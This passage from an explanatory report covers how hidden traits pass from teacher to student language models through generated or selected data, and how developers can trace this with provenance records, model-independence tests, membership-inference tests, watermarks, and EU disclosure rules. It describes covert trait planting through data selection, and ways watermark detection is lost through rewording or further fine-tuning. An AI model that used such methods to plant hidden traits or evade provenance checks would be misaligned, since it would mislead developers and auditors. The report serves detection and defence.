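| Random numbers with some masked in training | The mask | Train without the mask |
| Text from a generator optimized for its effect on a student | The generator's reward | Reject the data |
| Scores from a biased evaluator | The evaluator's instructions | Use another evaluator |

Recording the base model's name is most useful for number lists, because giving the teacher and student different initializations blocks much of the transfer through such data, though not quite all of it. The name is a much less reliable guide for ordinary text, which can pass a preference from one model to an unrelated one.

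Recording where data came from does little to stop a trait from being transmitted through the selection of examples. Every preference pair could be human writing, correctly attributed, and the choice of pairs could still carry the trait. A supplier might truthfully describe the selection step as "filtered with a language model" but leave out the system prompt that told the model to love owls. The record therefore has to describe the selection in enough detail for someone else to repeat it.

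An honest supplier may also not know that its teacher has a trait. If the teacher acquired the trait from an earlier teacher, the newer teacher's own prompts and fine-tuning data might look harmless. A complete record would then give no warning, but once someone discovered the trait, developers could use the record to trace which other datasets and students came from the same teacher.

Buying datasets from several suppliers might offer some protection. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes consensus decoding, a method by Narang and colleagues that keeps a trait from showing in a model's behaviour when only a minority of the datasets for a task carry it. Using several suppliers presumably helps only if they don't all use the same teacher, and a developer would need their records to check.

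### Testing whether two models are related

Records can be missing or wrong, as Tang and colleagues found for the starting weights of some published models. A developer who has the weights of both the teacher and the student can test directly whether the two models share an origin.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, test whether two models are related by comparing the order of their hidden units, which is arbitrary. Networks with separate random starts have similar units in the same positions only by chance, but a fine-tuned model mostly keeps the order of its base. The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other and checks whether the pairing preserves their order. Among 210 pairs of models with the same architecture, it identified all 69 related pairs. One of the related models had trained on 750 billion more tokens than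 its base.

Someone could defeat this test by shuffling the hidden units without changing what the model does. A second test works despite shuffling and across different architectures, but it doesn't give exact p-values. A developer who wants to avoid a shared initialization can use either test to compare the teacher with the planned student before training. Neither test can detect whether a student trained on a teacher's text, because Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if their random initializations were independent, even if one learned from the other's outputs.

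In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) developed a test that doesn't need the suspect model's weights. Language models memorize examples from late in training slightly better than earlier ones. The original developer therefore measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each of a sample of the original training examples, and correlates these probabilities with the order in which the examples appeared. If the developer shuffled the data randomly, an unrelated model should show no correlation beyond chance.

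The correlations are small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many examples. For a correlation ρ over n examples, the test statistic is roughly ρ√n, and a p-value of 10⁻⁸ requires a statistic of about 5.6. With ρ = 0.05, that takes

n ≈ (5.6 / 0.05)² ≈ 12,500

examples, or 800,000 tokens at 64 tokens each. With ρ = 0.01, it takes 25 times as many. In practice, Kuditipudi and colleagues used 100,000 tokens for models derived from Pythia and 5 million for those derived from OLMo. They tested over 40 fine-tuned models and obtained p-values of about 10⁻⁸ or lower for all but six.

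The test also revealed an error in the public documentation for one Pythia model. The documentation stated that the model had trained on a version of the dataset without duplicates, but the test indicated that it had trained on the version with duplicates, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰. Apparently nobody had noticed the error, although researchers often use this model to study training.

A dataset buyer may have only text, not a model to query. One version of the test looks for phrases that the text shares with the original training data, and needed 12.8 million tokens to reach a median p-value of 0.0006. Another version retrains the last part of the original model on reshuffled data and checks whether the text is unusually probable under the original. With 640 tokens from a 7-billion-weight OLMo model, the median p-value was 0.001, but a quarter of the trials gave 0.06 or more. In smaller models,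 this version lost its power once the suspect model had been fine-tuned on as little as 1% of the original amount of data. All these tests require the order of the training data, which most companies keep private, and nobody has tried them on lists of numbers.

### Watermarks that pass to students

A watermark is a pattern in a model's word choices that only someone with a secret key can detect. In the scheme behind Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, the key and the last few tokens determine a pseudo-random number R between 0 and 1 for each possible next token. If p is the probability the model gives a token, it picks the token with the largest

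R^(1/p)

Suppose "grey" has a probability of 0.8 and "overcast" 0.2, with R values of 0.5 and 0.9. The results are 0.5^1.25 ≈ 0.42 and 0.9^5 ≈ 0.59, so the model writes "overcast". Across many keys, each word still appears as often on average as it would without the watermark. But anyone with the key can recompute R for a long text and see that the chosen tokens have unusually high values.

A student trained on watermarked text learns some of the teacher's word choices, so a watermark is a hidden signal that passes from teacher to student. Unlike a preference for owls passed on through number lists, it does not depend on shared weights, because any student can learn the choices from the text.

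*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) showed that the key's owner can detect these traces in the student. If the student's weights are public, the owner feeds it watermarked text and scores its predictions. Detection is harder if only the student's answers are available. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports that at least 10% of the training data had to be watermarked in that case.

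Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) improved on the answers-only test in *Watermark Basins*. They compute the gradient that would make a separate, clean model more likely to write the student's answers. They compute similar gradients for the teacher's text under the real key and 999 decoy keys, then remove the directions in which clean models commonly vary. If the student's gradient matches the real key's gradient better than it matches nearly all the decoys', the student probably trained on the teacher's text. They tried this on 1,200 students of 24 kinds, with 135 million to 8.2 billion weights.

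| Test | Access to the student | Watermarked share of its data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sander and colleagues, 2024 | Weights | 5% | p below 10⁻⁵ |
| Sander and colleagues, 2026 | Predictions on the actual training text | 100% | p = 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰ |
| Chang and colleagues, key combined with one previous token | Answers only | 100% | 79% of students detected, at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
| Chang and colleagues, key combined with three previous tokens | Answers only | 100% | 45% of students detected, at a 0.1% false-positive rate |

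With three previous tokens, the new test did no better than chance when 10% or less of the data was watermarked. This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier 10% figure, because the watermarks differed. The 2024 experiments raised the logits of a quarter of the vocabulary by 3, which multiplies those tokens' odds by about 20 relative to the rest. Chang and colleagues mostly used watermarks that leave the teacher's average probabilities unchanged, and their students trained on only 1,900 examples.

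Detection also depends on which subject the auditor asks about. At a 1% false-positive rate, the three-token test detected 83% of students trained on maths from their answers to similar maths problems, but only 4% from coding questions and 1% from ordinary chat. Further fine-tuning on clean reasoning examples nearly eliminated detection, even with the easier one-token watermark, while further reinforcement learning had little effect.

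A trait may have transferred even if no watermark is detected. The watermark was detected in 16% of students trained with LoRA at rank 16 and in all of them at rank 512, whereas Feng and colleagues found that animal preferences transferred best at low ranks. Their explanation might cover both results, since a preference is a simple change and a watermark consists of many unrelated word choices. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), a complete rewrite removes the watermark, but when Draganov and colleagues had another model reword a teacher's answers, students still acquired much of the preference.

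Since 2 August 2026, the EU has required AI providers to mark generated content, so watermarks should become more common. Anthropic is adding a watermark to Claude's text and plans to offer a way to check for it. The watermark works poorly on short or factual passages and on code, and it can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. A dataset buyer could use it to check a supplier's claim that people wrote the data, but it wouldn't reveal what instructions Claude received or how someone selected the examples.

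Providers of scores can also mark the models trained on those scores. The hidden preferences in *Radioactive Feedback* were meant for this purpose. Li and colleagues flagged all eight students they had marked and none of 40 unmarked models. The test needed only the students' answers, but the provider has to plant the preference before training begins.

### What developers have to disclose

The most specific legal requirement is the EU's, under which providers of general-purpose AI models must publish a summary of their training content using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce this since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

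A provider that fine-tunes a general-purpose model already on the EU market must name it, which often identifies the student's base. Whether the provider also has to name the teacher depends on how it obtained the data:

| Source of the data | What the provider must publish | Teacher | Selection step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model generates it for the provider | The model's name if it is on the market, otherwise information about it | Named or described | Not required |
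| A large public dataset | Its name and a link | Not required | General approach, if the provider used only part of it |
| A smaller public dataset | A general description | Not required | Not required |
| An existing private dataset from a third party | Its name if publicly known, otherwise a general description | Not required | Not required |

A public dataset counts as large if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of its type in the training set. Ten thousand short number lists would fall far below that threshold in any large language model's training set, so a provider that downloaded them would not have to name the dataset or the teacher model that generated it.

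The first row includes models that only give feedback in reinforcement learning, so it should cover a biased evaluator. It excludes models that clean or enrich data, so it probably also excludes models that only select examples. The template does not require the teacher's system prompt or fine-tuning data.

The template's weak coverage of data selection is partly deliberate. The European Commission wanted to protect trade secrets, including exactly how providers curate data, and the template's section on removing illegal content explicitly excludes data selection practices. The Commission designed the template mainly to help copyright holders and others exercise their legal rights, and they need the names of sources more than the reasons for choosing one example over another.

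*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the current edition of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) guide to attacks on AI systems, including data poisoning, and defences against them. NIST describes the guidance as voluntary, so it does not oblige anyone to record the teacher model or the selection step.

The signing standards also can't replace disclosure. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends a system for signing media files to training datasets and models, so that users can detect tampering. A supplier could use it, or the OpenSSF standard, to protect a full account of the teacher and the selection step, but users can check that a file is unchanged even if the supplier never wrote such an account.
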